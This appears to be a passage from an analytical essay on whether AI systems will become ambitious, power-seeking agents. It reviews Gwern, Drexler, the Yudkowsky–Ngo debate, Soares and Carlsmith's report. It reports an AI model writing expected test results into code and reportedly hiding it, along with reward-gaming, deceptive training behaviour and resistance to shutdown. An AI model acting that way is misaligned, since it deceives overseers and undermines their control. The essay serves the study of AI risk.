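Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that in markets and on battlefields, the need for fast reactions can justify handing tactical control to AI despite the risks. The incentive to hand over strategic decisions is weak, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people have time to evaluate advice. Amdahl's law supports this argument as long as the rest of the work is slow, since skipping human review then saves little time. A one-day review hardly matters in a two-year project, but if AI cut the other work to two days, the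 review would take a third of the total time and competitors would have a reason to skip it.

### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. Learning involves many choices, such as which part of a picture to examine, how long to spend on a problem, what to look up and which example to study next. He counts these choices as actions, and argues that a system that learns to make them well will outperform one that doesn't make them itself.

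A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it needs to find the dose above which a drug works, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random doses, it needs on the order of a thousand results to locate the threshold to within a thousandth. If it chooses the doses, it can test the middle of the remaining range each time and halve the uncertainty, so ten tests are enough. In general, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

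Some useful data also exists only if the learner acts. A collection of random robot-arm movements will probably contain no successful grips, because a grip takes a long series of precise movements. A robot that tries its best guess, sees what happens and tries again can learn to grip. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself and improved from professional to superhuman level, partly by exploring positions that no human game contained.

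These examples support Gwern's claim that choosing helps learning, but he uses "action" much more broadly than Karnofsky did. He even counts attention, a mechanism that lets a network give some parts of its input more weight than others. By that standard Google Maps is an agent when it selects which roads to examine, and Karnofsky's tool could have any amount of this agency and still be a tool. A tool can also propose experiments for people to approve. Only the robot that needs thousands of quick attempts clearly breaks Karnofsky's limits, and a simulator would handle some of those cases. None of these choices requires a goal beyond the task. For example, a program that picks the next dose to test does so to reduce the error in its estimate of the threshold.

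YouTube is a harder case for the tool proposal. It moved from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to training its recommendations with reinforcement learning (RL), which takes account of their later effects. Gwern reports that one of the developers called this the largest single launch improvement in two years and explained, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The system only displays suggestions, as a tool is supposed to. But its reward depends on what people do after seeing them, so training strengthens whatever successfully steers people. Leaving the final click to users does not prevent this if the developers reward the tool for the results of its users' choices.

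### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can do everything a tool can do. Its best possible average score therefore can't be lower than a tool's. When acting doesn't help, the agent can match the tool by only communicating.

The inequality is correct, but it holds between the best possible agent and the best possible tool. A real agent has to learn when acting doesn't help. Gwern himself says that it needs enough data to learn this, and a long enough future for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

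Suppose a tool always displays an answer, which is worth 10 points per task, and an agent must try acting 50 times to find out whether acting is worth more. If acting is worth only 8 points, the agent loses 100 points while it learns. That loss is small over 10,000 tasks, where the agent gets 99,900 points to the tool's 100,000, but larger in proportion over 100 tasks, where it gets 900 to the tool's 1,000. If acting is worth 12 points, the agent gains an extra 20,000 points over 10,000 tasks, so it finishes ahead unless one of its early experiments does at least that much damage.

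So the proof works best where mistakes do little harm and the task can be repeated endlessly, as in video games and online recommendations, and worst for rare decisions with serious consequences. Gwern also grants that agents can be harder to build and need much more computation to train. The score J includes only what someone has chosen to measure, so an agent can beat a tool on J and still be the worse choice because of harm that J leaves out.

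### Services and predictors

Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, developed Comprehensive AI Services, the most detailed alternative to the agent picture. In this model, people reach very advanced AI by automating research and development one task at a time, producing a large collection of systems that each provide a service. One of those services is developing new services, so the collection can become as general as any single agent. This answers an objection in *Superintelligence* that nobody could write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy.

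Drexler gives the example of a superb translation system, which might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering. If its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use all its computation on the text in front of it, because anything else is waste. He concludes that intelligence and knowledge don't in themselves give a system wider goals. He supports this with Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, since if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, it can also go with a small goal that ends when the task does. He suggests similarly that developers can optimise advice to produce good results if people follow it, without optimising it to make them follow it.

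Drexler expected people to want systems that plan and act, and he counted agents among the services. But he doubted the need for a single self-modifying agent with goals about everything. He also warned that there is no clear boundary between agents and other systems, that services might combine into something that behaves like an agent, and that people might build money-maximisers on purpose. In his blog post *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo wrote that the ideas were well worth engaging with but that he was sceptical of many of the conclusions.

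Language models are mixed evidence for this picture. One model now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions, tasks that Drexler had imagined many specialised systems doing. He has since accepted that this significantly weakens his claim that a single general system would be needlessly complicated, though he doesn't think it settles the question.

However, language models gave defenders of tool AI a new argument. During pretraining, a model takes no actions and doesn't choose its data, yet pretraining used nearly all the computation behind early chatbots such as GPT-3.5. The training that made them helpful added only a little. On this view, agents will exist and be useful, but most of their intelligence will come from a predictor that is not itself an agent.

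This counts against Gwern's claim that a tool can only give its best guess on static data and can't improve itself much from there, since models trained on static data became very capable. But those models learned to predict human text, which is full of people pursuing goals, and Gwern noticed that GPT-3 could imitate agents without having been trained as one. Developers of reasoning models have also put far more computation into RL since then.

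### How the forecast fared

By 2016, Karnofsky had moved away from the tool AI proposal. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he wrote that RL might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He also no longer expected to be able to read a system's reasoning, because deep learning and RL made that extremely hard. A trained network may go straight from observations to actions, without producing a list of scored options to display. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

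For a while, events seemed to favour his earlier view. In April 2023, West (2023) asked an online forum *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, and the answers differed widely. JP Addison thought both camps had been fairly wrong, since AI had become far more general than the tool camp expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Daniel Kokotajlo thought developers were clearly heading towards agents, and said he would consider himself very wrong if the leading systems were still basically autocomplete five years later.

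He didn't have to wait five years. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects statements from 2025 in which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI promoted agents as the next stage of their business. It also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which measured exponential growth in the length of tasks AI could complete. By late 2026 the leading models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

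Part of the change from tool to agent took very little engineering. A language model writes a command as text, a short program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next one. This replaces "show the user A" with "carry out A" and doesn't change the first step, choosing A. Karnofsky had argued that programmers could keep an AI as a tool by separating the two steps, but the same separation made it easy for anyone to turn a tool into an agent. Developers then trained models to do well at long tasks of this kind.

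So Gwern and the system administrator were right about what people would build. This is strong evidence for the demand step, at least for ordinary commercial work. Karnofsky was right that very capable systems could start out as something close to tools, but they didn't stay that way once agents were worth more.

Gwern's arguments about speed, money and learning don't settle whether the agents have ambitious goals, because they apply equally to an agent that fixes a bug and stops. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote the expected test results directly into its code, as in attempt C in the dates example. Some users said it also hid the cheating. This is good evidence of misfit but not of ambitious goals, since a model whose only goal is to pass the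 tests has nothing more to pursue once they pass.

The demand for agents could make their goals more ambitious in one way, by lengthening the jobs they are trained on. If companies move from training agents on hour-long jobs to training them on the results of running a business for a year, even a goal that ends with the task can be ambitious.

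## Yudkowsky's claim that hard tasks need consequentialist reasoning, and Ngo's objections

Gwern argued that people would build agents because agents are worth more and learn better. Yudkowsky instead argued that a system good enough at very hard tasks would probably choose its actions or answers by their predicted consequences, even if its makers wanted only answers. He set out a short version of this claim, the planning step, in his Arbital entry on consequentialist cognition.

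### How blind selection could produce a planner

Repeating what worked, as the Pong player does, is common in nature. A rat can get through a familiar maze by repeating the turns that led to food last time, but this fails if someone moves the walls. Natural selection has the same weakness. Spiders spin webs that catch flies because spiders with worse webs left fewer descendants, not because anything predicted what a web would do. Without prediction, natural selection couldn't adjust human desires in advance for the effects of contraception.

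But natural selection also produced people, who do forecast. So a process without foresight can produce a system that has it, if foresight helps with what the process selects for. Training by reward has no foresight either, since it only strengthens behavior that scored well. Yudkowsky worries that enough of this training will eventually produce planners too, because some of the most effective policies a network could learn include reasoning about consequences. He also suggests that to become clever enough for hard tasks, a system may have to choose which thoughts to pursue by how useful they are likely to be.

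He writes that consequentialism "may to some extent be a convergent or default outcome" of optimising anything hard enough, and he hedges his supporting points with "perhaps" and "we might". He says that attempts to build useful AI without it are harder than they look, but not doomed.

The caution is justified, because evolution provides evidence on both sides. Natural selection has worked on the ancestors of butterflies for as long as on the ancestors of people, but only people can design bridges. Strong optimisation evidently produces planning only when planning helps solve the problem. Yudkowsky later suggested that early humans faced such a problem. Once outwitting one another began to matter, selection favoured brains that could model other minds, and that ability could then be applied to new subjects. Brains shaped by making handaxes and scheming turned out to be able to build nuclear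 reactors, although that ability had never helped anyone's ancestors have more children.

Yudkowsky also uses evolution to support the misfit step. Natural selection favoured whatever left the most descendants, yet people want good food and company, and many choose to have no children. He concludes that optimising hard for one thing tends to produce desires for other things that were correlated with it. Ngo replies that early humans couldn't have aimed at genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. Language models do have a concept of obedience, so this obstacle doesn't apply to them, although training still might not make them obedient.

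### The danger in the plan

Yudkowsky made a stronger case in September 2021, in a debate with Richard Ngo, later the first author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Nate Soares moderated the debate on a chat server run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. The chat log was the first in a series that ended in March 2022 with *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, a conversation with the researcher Rohin Shah.

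Ngo suggested that AI might understand the world far better than people do while having much less of what he called agency, meaning large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them for a long time. Such a system could solve intellectual problems without trying to achieve anything in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output has effects in the world, and that a system searching for a plan to build a new kind of machine is already choosing among courses of action by their outcomes.

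To separate this point from any idea of motive, Yudkowsky asked people to imagine a broken time machine instead of a mind. The machine outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips. If killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips, its outputs will kill them, even though it has no feelings or intentions. In his argument, the danger comes from the facts about which actions lead to which outcomes, and from a search strong enough to find them.

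Soares restated the argument using a plan to found a company. If the plan makes almost anyone who follows it rich, whatever goes wrong along the way, it must include ways of dealing with problems, such as how to find a competitor's weak points and put pressure on them. These corrections keep the plan working toward its goal, whoever wrote it and whatever the goal is. The plan's parts must also work together, which Soares compared to the light in a laser all pointing the same way. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges loses an orange for nothing, and is wasteful in the same way as Omohundro's traveller driving in circles.

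The comparison also explains why Yudkowsky expected such a system to be hard to switch off. A plan for a difficult goal has to get around almost every disturbance, but the system's operators want it to make an exception for their own attempts to stop or redirect it. Yudkowsky thought the analogy was a good one, and said that groups of researchers had spent days trying to design a system with that exception and failed.

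Yudkowsky argued that training would produce a general planner rather than a specialist because hard problems break down into many smaller ones, and a method that works on all of them is easier to find than a separate trick for each. His example is a system that learns to drive red cars. It will also be able to drive blue cars, even if its makers never show it one, because the two skills have almost everything in common. He thought that designing advanced machinery and outmanoeuvring people were related in the same way, though less obviously.

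Yudkowsky said that this holds only by default. He believed that someone with a complete understanding of minds could build a superintelligence with almost any property, even the belief that 2 + 2 = 5. His claim was about the first powerful systems that people are likely to build with methods like today's.

### A planner that only writes plans

Ngo argued that a system can do consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist. His best counterexample, which resembles Karnofsky's tool AI, is a system that receives a description of a situation and a goal and writes a plan for getting from one to the other. The situation might be entirely made up. The system reasons about consequences to write the plan, but it doesn't choose its words to bring about any outcome.

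Yudkowsky accepted that such a system makes sense and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he argued that if someone describes the real world to it and carries out its plan, it does what an agent would do, and that only a line of code separates it from an agent. He added that training a system on made-up situations wouldn't guarantee that its goals were only about those situations.

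Ngo hoped that training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its thinking on the problem and 1% on manipulating whoever carried out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% is lethal in a system clever enough to design microscopic machines, and that the system need not distinguish between the two kinds of thinking. In a search for ways to make paperclips, for example, persuading a bystander and bending wire are both steps that lead to paperclips.

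Yudkowsky is right that leaving the last step to people gives little protection if they can't judge the plan. But he treats two different dangers as one. The first is a plan that achieves the stated goal by harmful means, which can happen even if the planner has no goal of its own. The second is a planner that writes misleading plans to get something it wants. His argument makes a good case for the first danger. To establish the second, he would need a separate reason to think that the planner wants anything beyond a good plan, because the usefulness of planning doesn't show this.

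Yudkowsky hides this gap by using "consequentialist" in two senses. The Arbital entry distinguishes consequentialists, which forecast results, from pseudoconsequentialists, which don't. In the debate, he counted a mindless time machine as consequentialist because of what its outputs do, and called a cat a "baby consequentialist" because it reliably ends up with the mouse. If the word covers anything that reliably gets results, hard tasks obviously need consequentialism, but we can then infer much less about what the system would do in a situation unlike any it has met.

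### Narrower skills and smaller goals

Ngo thought training could separate abilities that Yudkowsky grouped together. People combine scientific talent with ambition partly because of how they evolved. They had to survive in a harsh environment and compete for status, and the genome passes on so little knowledge that each child has to learn about the world from scratch. A network trained on mathematics faces none of these conditions. GPT-3, then the best-known language model, could do some reasoning but soon became incoherent on long tasks. Ngo expected that an agent trained on experiments lasting hours might likewise become incoherent after a month, because nothing in its training had rewarded long-term memory.

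Yudkowsky doubted that training would leave such tidy gaps. He recalled a language model trained with a memory of about 380 tokens (pieces of text) that turned out to work with about 4,000. He accepted, though, that proving theorems is safer than doing science, because a computer can check the result and the system needn't know that the physical world exists. He therefore thought it might be possible to build a superhuman theorem-prover that wasn't an agent. A scientist, by contrast, has to form hypotheses about the world and design experiments to distinguish them, which is already a search for actions with particular effects.

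In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written later that month, Ngo predicted that AI would become superhuman at theorem-proving, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of research while still falling well short of full generality. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine with" an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not with one designing microscopic machines.

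Language models have since become much better at mathematics without becoming the specialists that Ngo had considered possible. The same models also write software and work as agents, so Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars has held up well as a claim about breadth of skills. But a model can have a wide range of skills without having ambitious goals.

Ngo also questioned whether goals had to be about outcomes. He saw no reason why "obey" should be a less natural goal than "make paperclips" for an AI trained on a great deal of data that rewards obedience. He guessed that the drive to obey might end up about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes override that instinct, but he thought obedience that strong would be a good start. Yudkowsky answered that rules are a clumsy way to get results, because in a complicated world even a simple goal can require complicated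 behaviour. He argued that a planner can work out that behaviour from the goal, while a rulebook would need an unmanageable number of rules to produce it.

This is a good argument against replacing planning with rules, and Ngo agreed with it. But he had meant obedience as a high-level goal for a system that plans, which doesn't require an enormous rulebook. A good assistant can plan a complicated journey because someone asked for it, and cancel it when told to. Yudkowsky still thought obedience was unnatural for a powerful planner, for the reason given in the laser comparison, but the session ended before he had made the case.

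Yudkowsky and Ngo came closest to agreement over the length of training tasks. Ngo attributed most of the risk of catastrophe to systems trained mainly by open-ended RL, in which an agent pursues goals in a rich environment for a long time. He was less worried about RL on bounded tasks. Yudkowsky said he could agree with a version of Ngo's account of the training methods Ngo expected, but that it depended entirely on the tasks being bounded and little or not at all on human feedback. If both were right, a task's scope matters more for the goals step than the planning it requires.

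Ngo thought open-ended training was a long way off because feedback from the real world is slow and rich artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky disagreed about the environments, arguing that setting a hard problem usually takes less intelligence than solving it.

### Trusting one idea too far

Ngo's most general objection was to Yudkowsky's method. He granted that a very consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but doubted that Yudkowsky could predict much from this idea alone about the years leading up to one, since other facts would matter too. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about the future of AI, Yudkowsky had put great weight on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly uses its gains in intelligence to make itself smarter. AI then advanced enormously without it, largely because developers used bigger networks and more computing power.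 In the second log, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether consequentialism might also prove less important to AI's progress than Yudkowsky expected.

Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed self-improvement would take AI far beyond human level, but hadn't ruled out other ways of getting close to human level. He said his mistake was overlooking a duller route that came first. This reply defends his claim about self-improvement but concedes most of what Ngo needed for his objection. If one duller route to powerful AI could come first, another might produce useful systems that don't resemble single-minded planners.

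Yudkowsky's view rested on expected utility theory, which Omohundro had also used. Ngo then asked what successful predictions the theory had made in advance. Yudkowsky offered everyday examples. If a new regulation stops people from making money in one way, they look for another way that it doesn't cover. Ngo thought this didn't count because everyone already expected it, and a theory that fits known facts well can still be wrong about new ones. Yudkowsky said that natural selection and humans were the only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, and that people who refused to reason from them would be relying on some other theory without admitting it.

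Both Yudkowsky and Ngo have a point, but Ngo's matters more for the argument about training. The everyday examples show that people work around obstacles to get what they want, but not how single-minded the first powerful AI systems will be. People are a poor guide to that because they want many things and often drop goals. Yudkowsky said that such quirks start to fade at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. But von Neumann is weak evidence for a trend, because he is only one person and he held strong political opinions as well as doing mathematics.

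### How much time a modest system buys

Even if developers can build useful AI without ambitious goals, they may not stay safe for long, because someone else can build AI that has such goals. This problem was central to much of the debate. Yudkowsky expected that after the first developers reached AI that could become dangerously superhuman, they would have between three months and two years before too many others had it. He thought somebody would have to use that time to prevent the rest from destroying the world, which he called a pivotal act. His usual example was to build tiny machines that melt every graphics processor, the kind of chip used for AI, though he said he had chosen it only to show how drastic the act would have to be.

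This is why Yudkowsky didn't find limited systems reassuring. "I can build you a very safe rock", he told Ngo, but a rock wouldn't save anyone. His usual test of a powerful AI was to put two strawberries on a plate that were identical down to their cells. That would require a new branch of engineering in an area without complete simulations that take little compute. He thought the first system able to do it would be a dangerous planner.

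Ngo's main candidate for a useful act was AI safety research. He expected AI to become superhuman at research before it became superhuman at seeking power, so it could help solve the problem in time. Yudkowsky thought this was one of the worst tasks to choose, because it would involve writing AI code and modelling human psychology in detail, and people would have to judge the results without the automatic check that a proof allows. He thought an AI that could be trusted with this work would already be the safe AI that the research was supposed to produce.

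Suppose a developer is one year ahead of its rivals, and learning to make a dangerous system safe would take ten years of research at human speed. A modest AI does three quarters of that work almost instantly, but people have to do the rest, mainly checking. That takes two and a half years, eighteen months longer than the developer's lead. Either the AI has to take over more of the checking, which raises Yudkowsky's worry about trusting it, or something else has to slow the rivals down.

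Ngo suggested two ways to hold back AI projects. AI might help monitor every project well enough for the United States and China to cooperate without fear of secret racing, or it might produce evidence of danger that would scare leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky replied that governments wouldn't accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that an AI persuasive enough to change leaders' minds would be manipulating them with superhuman skill. But the evidence needn't depend on the AI's persuasiveness. Researchers can show leaders an experiment in which a model deceives its trainers, and other researchers can repeat it. Ngo expected such evidence to accumulate, and expected governments to put at least as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into fighting COVID.

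Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic about governments. He thought stopping AI development worldwide would take an effort something like a world war, because AI is profitable and existing chip factories would have to close. Carl Shulman, another participant, agreed that a ban would be much harder than the ban on chemical weapons. But he pointed out that the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, which runs through ASML, a company that makes the machines that print circuits. He guessed that if ASML and its suppliers vanished, replacing them would take between two and ten years. Yudkowsky found this reasonable and became somewhat less pessimistic about controlling chips.

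The delay Shulman describes would come from control over factories, which doesn't require AI. This is consistent with both Yudkowsky's view that a modest system can't gain much time by itself and Ngo's view that such a system might be enough if governments provide the delay.

A long period of useful but limited AI would help Ngo's case too, because people could study such systems and get used to taking the risks seriously. Yudkowsky mostly expected less than five years between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world if someone scaled it up. A period of useful but limited AI has now begun, in which models do a day's skilled work while people remain in charge, but it hasn't yet lasted long enough to refute his estimate.

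The dispute over delay is about whether building capable AI without ambitious goals would be enough, assuming developers can do it. It doesn't settle whether training on hard tasks produces such goals. If Yudkowsky is right that building such AI wouldn't be enough, the danger comes from the least careful developer and not from anything that training on hard tasks must produce.

### Wanting things "in the behaviorist sense"

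After chatbots became popular, some people asked when those who had predicted agents would admit their mistake, since language models didn't seem to want anything. Soares answered in November 2023 with *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He pointed out that language models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and claimed that this weakness and their apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact.

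Soares used "wanting" to mean only a pattern of behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it keeps steering back towards it through many different obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, even if they knew nothing about its insides. Long real-world tasks are full of surprises, so a system that wandered off after each one would never finish. Soares called his point almost tautological.

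He then made a second claim, with what he said was even less argument, that a system need not want what its makers trained it to pursue, just as people ended up wanting good meals rather than descendants. A system trained on long tasks might therefore be excellent at removing obstacles but have the wrong goal, and people who tried to shut it down would be among the obstacles.

Soares's definition of wanting covers too little. A language model can answer "what would get the most of X?" and, a minute later, the same question about Y. If someone connects its answers to a program that carries them out, the combined system steers towards X or Y, as its user chooses. It wants things in Soares's sense, but whoever types the next request can change what it wants. Defenders of Soares replied in the comments that this still counts as wanting, and that whether people can see and control what an AI wants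 is a separate question. That is a fair defence of the title, but whether the AI is dangerous depends on the answer to that separate question.

A later reviewer of the post made a similar complaint and described several ways a system could be good at long tasks without turning on people. For example, it might also want to act with integrity, and might put integrity first whenever it conflicted with the task, much as people can be both determined and honest.

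Suppose a coding agent spends a day on a stubborn bug and fixes it after trying six approaches. In Soares's sense, it wanted the bug fixed. Like Russell's coffee robot, it had some reason to resist being switched off before it finished. But that day's work is no evidence of what the agent would do the next morning, when its user asks it to plan a holiday. An agent with an ambitious goal would try to use the holiday to advance that goal, while one that wanted only to finish its current task would just plan the holiday.

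## Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) made an argument that was narrower and easier to check than Omohundro's claims about advanced AI of any design or Yudkowsky's about any system good enough at very hard tasks. Carlsmith described one kind of AI system, asked whether people would build it and lose control of it by 2070, and gave each stage of that scenario a probability. He avoided talk of maximising utility, and relied less than some earlier writers on an AI that rapidly improves itself or on one project coming to dominate the world.

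### Three properties

Carlsmith calls the dangerous kind an APS system, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. It has three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
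- Strategic awareness: the models it plans with are accurate enough to predict what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

A forest fire spreads reliably but doesn't count as a planner. AlphaGo plans, but its model of the world covers only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. Carlsmith was unsure whether AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, forecasts the results of its moves. A system that writes a business plan on request isn't an agentic planner unless it chooses its words to promote some objective of its own. This condition excludes Ngo's plan-writer, which Yudkowsky had thought a single line of code could turn into an agent.

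The definition of an APS system requires little of the system's goals. A planner's objectives needn't be simple, long-term or consistent across situations, and it may have none until someone gives it a task. A coding agent whose only goal is to fix one bug could therefore be an APS system. The definition alone doesn't explain why such systems would have ambitious goals.

### Six premises

Carlsmith calls power-seeking misaligned when the designers didn't intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to town A but not to town B. This behavior is harmful and misaligned, but it isn't power-seeking. The AI would be seeking power if it hacked into more computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when people tried to take the grid away from it.

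The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises before it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways if deployed than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
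| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and warned readers not to rely on it. When he used low or high probabilities for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Modest increases in the first five probabilities, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would double the original estimate.

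Of the five steps, demand and planning fall under premise 2, and misfit under premise 3. Carlsmith covers power through instrumental convergence, which he limits to APS systems that already plan in pursuit of a problematic objective. He treats it as an empirical claim that could be false. The grid AI might plan cleverly for town A and never consider a plan that involved seeking power, perhaps because training had discouraged such plans. He thought this would be a "delicate dance", since the AI would have to keep overlooking something it could work out from its own model.

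Ambitious goals matter to premise 3 because they are one of several things that would make a system harder to keep safe, but no premise is about them.

### Why people would build planners

Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, he counts that as an incentive to build flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer fireproof ones. AI systems could likewise end up planning because developers want them to, because the cheapest development methods produce planning, or because developers can't prevent it.

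Carlsmith gives the most weight to the usefulness of planning and strategic awareness. Planning helps in unfamiliar situations with little room for trial and error, like launching a product or running an experiment, and an accurate picture of people and institutions helps with the same work. But he is wary of this argument, since he thinks predictions that AI will need some ability because people use it for the same task have a poor record. One might have expected self-driving cars to need a broad understanding of their surroundings, but the cars of 2021 had little. Most of his 20% doubt about premise 2 comes from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness are less necessary than they seem.

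Available techniques could produce planners even for tasks that another design could handle. Many useful jobs have little training data, so the most efficient approach may be to train one general system that learns new tasks quickly and then adapt it. Carlsmith adds that training on huge amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation, and this has largely proved true of language models.

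Planning could also arise as a by-product of training, as Yudkowsky had suggested. Even a system trained only to predict text might learn to plan internally, and its designers might not be able to tell.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, disputed parts of this in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He agreed that people would have incentives to build systems that plan, but mainly because of the available techniques. He argued that practice can in principle replace planning altogether. A version of AlphaGo that never looked ahead could play as well as the real one if it trained on enough games, so planning is valuable because it reduces the experience needed. Carlsmith answered with tasks that nobody gets to practise, such as working out how to build a car on a new planet from whatever materials are there. This is convincing for such tasks, but it makes the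 case for planning depend on how new a task is, and plenty of valuable work is hard without being new.

Garfinkel also doubted that planning is a natural by-product of training, and thought the most relevant evidence would be models that do dramatically better when they have more time to think. Reasoning models now do, but their developers trained them to use that time, so they are better evidence that planning is useful than that it develops without being trained for.

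### Proxies and search

Carlsmith then describes how planners' objectives could go wrong if developers do build such systems, starting with proxies. A proxy is an objective that usually, but not always, goes together with the behaviour people want. The harder a system pursues a proxy, the more likely it is to stop behaving as people want. Researchers rewarded one AI for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again. Another AI, trained with human ratings to grasp an object, learned to move its hand so that it looked to the human as if it was grasping.

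Errors like these are usually easy to fix in weak systems. They become harder to foresee as AI gets better at finding solutions nobody would have thought of, and that ability is also a large part of what makes advanced AI worth having. Carlsmith expects a capable system to understand what people want, but the difficulty is getting it to pursue what people want for its own sake.

Problems with search, as Carlsmith calls them, can arise even when the reward is exactly right, because training doesn't directly set a system's aims. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, an AI may learn to find green arrows, and it will then go to the arrow even in a maze where the exit is elsewhere. Carlsmith also describes an experiment by Ackley and Littman, who evolved simulated creatures in a world where trees gave shelter from predators. The creatures became so attached to trees that, once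 past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them.

A system can learn to pursue a proxy instead of the real criterion because the proxy is simpler or gives faster feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, reaching the exit takes so many correct moves in a row that agents benefit from an extra reward for curiosity. Carlsmith also raises the more worrying possibility that a system that understood its situation might do well in training whatever its objectives were, because doing well leads to deployment and so to more influence. But once systems are sophisticated enough to understand the criteria, the best performers might be those that really care about them. He says it is an open empirical question how often search goes wrong.

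These examples are good evidence that training can produce goals the designers didn't intend, but hardly any evidence that it produces ambitious ones. Looking for arrows is no more ambitious a goal than looking for exits, and the goal of circling the blocks can end with the race. Only the system that behaves well in order to be deployed has a goal that extends beyond its training, and that goal is a premise of the argument.

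### Limits on time and scope

Carlsmith suggests that developers might control how far into the future a system's goals extend. A system with short-term objectives, which he calls myopic, has little time to gain power and use it. It also has less reason to give something up now for influence later, for example by behaving well until people deploy it. This protection is incomplete because a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time.

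Carlsmith sees two obstacles to keeping AI systems myopic. The first is that people have long-term aims and will want AI to run factories, manage companies and pursue political outcomes. Myopic systems could do parts of these jobs while people stayed in charge, but, as Gwern had argued, competition would push towards automating more and more of the whole. The second is that training gives developers little direct control over a system's objectives, including how far ahead they reach. Long training processes, such as RL on tasks with many sequential steps, "seem likely to result in non-myopia by default".

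That sentence is the closest Carlsmith comes in the report to saying that training on outcomes produces ambitious goals, and he doesn't argue for it. He immediately adds that myopia is a fairly coarse property, and so may be easier than most to produce and check for. The sentence is also weaker than the argument requires, since a goal can span a task of many steps and still end when the task does. Carlsmith treats ambitious goals as a risk that developers would have to manage and might mismanage, but he doesn't derive them from a training method.

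Developers could also limit a goal's scope. Carlsmith mentions objectives that penalise large effects on the world, rule out lying, or benefit less from extra resources. But developers would have to instil these through the same training, with the same problems of proxies and search. They could instead limit the system's abilities. An AI that is expert in one kind of science but bad at hacking and persuasion seems about as useful for curing cancer as a general one, and much less dangerous. But general systems adapt better when a job changes, and training a generalist first may be the efficient way to produce a specialist.

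Controlling a system's circumstances is another option. Someone who hires a contractor doesn't need him to share her goals. She pays him for the work and doesn't give him access to the company's bank account. This works as long as he can't break into the account.

These options help explain why Carlsmith gave premise 3 a probability of only 40%. He expected it to be very difficult to build an APS system that would avoid seeking power in every physically possible situation. But premise 3 concerns only the situations a system will actually encounter, and he thought that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might do much to prevent it in those situations.

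Nate Soares thought Carlsmith was far too hopeful. In an exchange published as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith described an AI whose only goal is to produce, in a single pass, a plan for a tiny machine that a second AI will rate highly. The plan would affect the world, but the first AI wouldn't have designed it to take over anything. Soares answered that anyone who could give a dangerous system a single myopic goal would already have solved the hard part of alignment. Carlsmith gave some weight to the thought that "maybe they just do what you train them to do". Soares compared hoping that alignment won't be very hard to hoping that one's code will have no bugs. Like Yudkowsky, he took his evidence from human evolution. Both men were guessing about whether training on limited tasks leaves a system with limited goals, and neither had experimental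 evidence.

### Couch potatoes and automated companies

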